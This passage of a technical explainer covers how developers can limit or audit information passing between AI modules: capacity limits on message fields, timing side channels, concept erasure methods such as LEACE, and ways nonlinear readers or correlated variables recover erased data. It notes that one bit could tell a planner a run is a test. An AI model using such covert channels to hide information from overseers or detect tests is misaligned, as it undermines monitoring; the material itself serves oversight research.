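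### Limiting what a message can carry

A developer can limit even undetected leaks by restricting what a message can contain. A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits. With eight permitted values, the limit is 3 bits per message, or 3,000 bits over 1,000 messages. The diffusion language models exchanged far larger messages. Each was a block of 4 by 128 numbers, which has room for 8,192 bits at 16 bits per number.

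The capacity limit holds for every variable, including undeclared ones, and for every reader, including one with a private key. Xu and colleagues accept the rule that processing can't add mutual information as right for this purpose, because it limits how many bits can get through a channel.

A message field with eight possible values can't lower a receiver's log loss by more than its 3-bit capacity if the receiver can run its prediction eight times. Without the message, the receiver could make a prediction for each value and average the eight. The average gives the true answer at least an eighth of the probability that the actual message would have given it, so the log loss is at most 3 bits higher. A receiver with less computing power might gain more than 3 bits from the message, because processing can create usable information. The argument doesn't help with the diffusion models' messages,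 because no receiver can try 2⁸¹⁹² values.

Small amounts of information can add up. Identifying one of 1,024 customers takes 10 bits, so a single 3-bit message can narrow the list to 128 customers, and four messages can identify the customer. A capacity limit therefore needs to cover the total sent over time. Even then, it doesn't restrict how important the information is, since one bit is enough to indicate to a planner that the current run is a test.

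The count of possible signals has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the sender can choose to send nothing, a field with eight values has nine possible signals. If it can choose which second of a minute to send in, the timing alone can carry another 5.9 bits, almost twice as much as the field. A gateway between the modules can prevent this by passing on exactly one permitted value at each fixed time. However, a planner may sometimes need to send an explanation that doesn't fit in the field. Developers could use narrow fields for routine messages and have people review the exceptions, which would be written as text.

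### Removing a variable from a message

A developer who can't shrink a latent message may be able to remove a declared variable from it before the receiver gets it. Researchers call this concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a widely used linear method, and proved what it achieves.

Suppose messages consist of two numbers. They average (3, 1) when the dock is occupied and (1, 1) when it is free, so a linear reader can use the first number to predict which. LEACE gives both groups the same average while changing the messages as little as possible, as measured by the average squared change. The edited message is

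r(m) = m − W⁺PW(m − μ),

where μ is the average of all messages. W rescales the numbers so that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another, P picks out the part of the rescaled message that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part.

The main theorem states that three conditions are equivalent: the groups have the same average message, each number in the message has zero covariance with the variable, and no linear reader has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including log loss, because replacing each message with its group's average never increases a linear reader's average loss. If the group averages are equal, the replaced messages are all identical, so a linear reader can't use them to distinguish the groups, and the usable information for linear readers is zero.

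The guarantee covers the messages used to fit the eraser and may not hold exactly for new ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can mislead auditors. A linear probe fully trained on the fitting data will, by construction, score an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the same data. That score is not evidence of protection, so the auditor has to test the probe on new messages.

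### Readers that erasure doesn't stop

Nonlinear readers may still recover the variable. In the earlier example where the dock is occupied exactly when two numbers match, the messages average (0, 0) whether or not the dock is occupied. LEACE would therefore leave them unchanged, and they would still carry the full bit.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measured how much nonlinear readers could recover after other erasure methods, though it did not test LEACE. It used text representations from BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned for particular tasks. After the best earlier method, nonlinear readers predicted a writer's race or a person's gender 12 to 14 percentage points better than always guessing the most common answer. Some of these methods were designed to be nonlinear. One maps the representation into a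 richer set of features and erases linearly there, which protects only against readers that are linear in those features.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the variable. It reduced the nonlinear readers' accuracy to near chance on all three datasets. When the method also had labels for the task, removing race only slightly reduced accuracy in judging sentiment or detecting whether a post mentioned another user. The reduction was larger when race and sentiment were more strongly related in the data. The evidence of protection still comes from the readers they tried, so it depends on the premise about reader strength. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

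A module that sorts messages into categories can undo linear protection. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a graph. Opposite quadrants have the same gender label, so no linear reader can predict gender better than chance, as measured by log loss. But a classifier that computes four linear scores and picks the highest can identify the quadrant, and a second classifier can then look up the gender. Picking the highest score is the only nonlinear step in either classifier, but it is enough to break the guarantee.

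They tested this on BERT representations of short biographies. After erasure, linear readers predicted gender at most 2 points better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained a pair of classifiers to recover gender. The first assigned each biography a label, and the second saw only that label. With four to eight possible labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. In a modular system, the first classifier could be a router that outputs one of eight values, so a field that meets a strict capacity limit could still convey a variable the developer had tried to erase.

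The labels in that experiment were chosen to reveal gender and didn't correspond to professions. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked much less. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a binary classifier can't leak more than the original limit if every reader can output only two fixed probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that later modules can recover an erased variable, but not that they usually will.

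Removing all mutual information would solve this problem for a single message, because no later processing could restore it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information a representation can keep when this is done, and describes a function that guarantees perfect erasure. The guarantee assumes that the representation takes finitely many values with a known distribution, which may be hard to estimate from limited data. Even perfect erasure applied to each message separately would not remove a secret that is split between two messages.

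### When the message is supposed to reveal something related

A variable is harder to erase when it is associated with information the receiver needs. Suppose a message should reveal whether the dock is occupied but not whether a particular worker is on shift. The dock is occupied 80 per cent of the time when she is on shift and 30 per cent when she isn't. If a linear score averages 1 for an occupied dock and 0 for a free one, regardless of her shift, it averages 0.8 when she is working and 0.3 when she isn't. In general, the difference is

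(π₁ − π₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the chances that the dock is occupied with and without her, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores for an occupied and a free dock.

LEACE has to reduce such differences to zero. If the shift and the dock are associated, it must remove the linear signal about the dock or leave messages about the same dock state that differ with her shift. In the second case, a reader who knows the dock's state can learn more about her shift from the message. He and colleagues prove that this conflict holds in general, then test it on image embeddings. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, they found this kind of leakage after LEACE with all four image models tested.

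Their medical example shows how an audit could miss information that remains after editing. A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are strongly associated, so the diagnosis alone allows a good guess about the tube. A reader of the LEACE-edited embeddings predicted the tube less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor who compared these results might conclude that the embeddings added nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still revealed something about the tube.

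In the warehouse, the dock's state alone predicts the worker's shift with an AUROC of 0.75. A reader that scores above 0.75 must be using something else in the message. A reader that scores 0.70 may also be doing so, while making poor use of the association between dock and shift. The auditor should therefore test messages about occupied and free docks separately.

He and colleagues also modified LEACE to equalise the averages within each task group. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost for linear readers and kept leakage within groups close to LEACE's level. The method needs labels for both the task and the sensitive variable, and its guarantee again covers only linear readers on the fitting data. A receiver can still use the diagnosis itself to guess about the tube.

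### When a flexible reader finds too much

Stronger readers are less likely to miss content, but they can also "find" structure that the system doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) demonstrates this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm first decides whether the dock is occupied and then chooses a route. Experimenters train a reversible map that translates the network's internal numbers into a new set, some of which stand for "dock occupied". They run the network on two scenes, copy the "dock occupied" numbers from the second run into the first, and translate the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of these swaps after which the network chooses the route the algorithm predicts.

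Most researchers use a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it under fairly mild assumptions. Two of these are that the network's internal numbers still identify its input and that some setting of those numbers can produce each output. A complicated enough map can then compute what the algorithm would do and set the numbers to produce that answer, so the map performs the computation that the experimenters attribute to the network.

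Experiments confirmed the problem in language models that had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, although they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to that score only in a fully trained model.

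The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such a map could be an extreme case of overfitting, and that it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. But in their experiments they scored the learned maps on test examples kept out of training, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough to prevent a false discovery.

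Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly, though it described nonlinear encodings in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

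How flexible the reader should be in an audit of messages depends on the claim being tested. A highly flexible reader is appropriate for testing whether someone could learn a worker's location from a forwarded photograph. Its success on new photographs shows that the information is available, even if extracting it requires complex processing by the reader.

Success with a flexible map is weak evidence that the receiver uses her location. Swapping whole messages between scenes that differ only in her location is a better test because it requires no learned map. If the auditor has to edit part of a message instead, a linear map is safer, and the auditor should repeat the procedure on a copy of the receiver with random weights. An edit that works equally well on both receivers is no evidence that the trained one uses her location.
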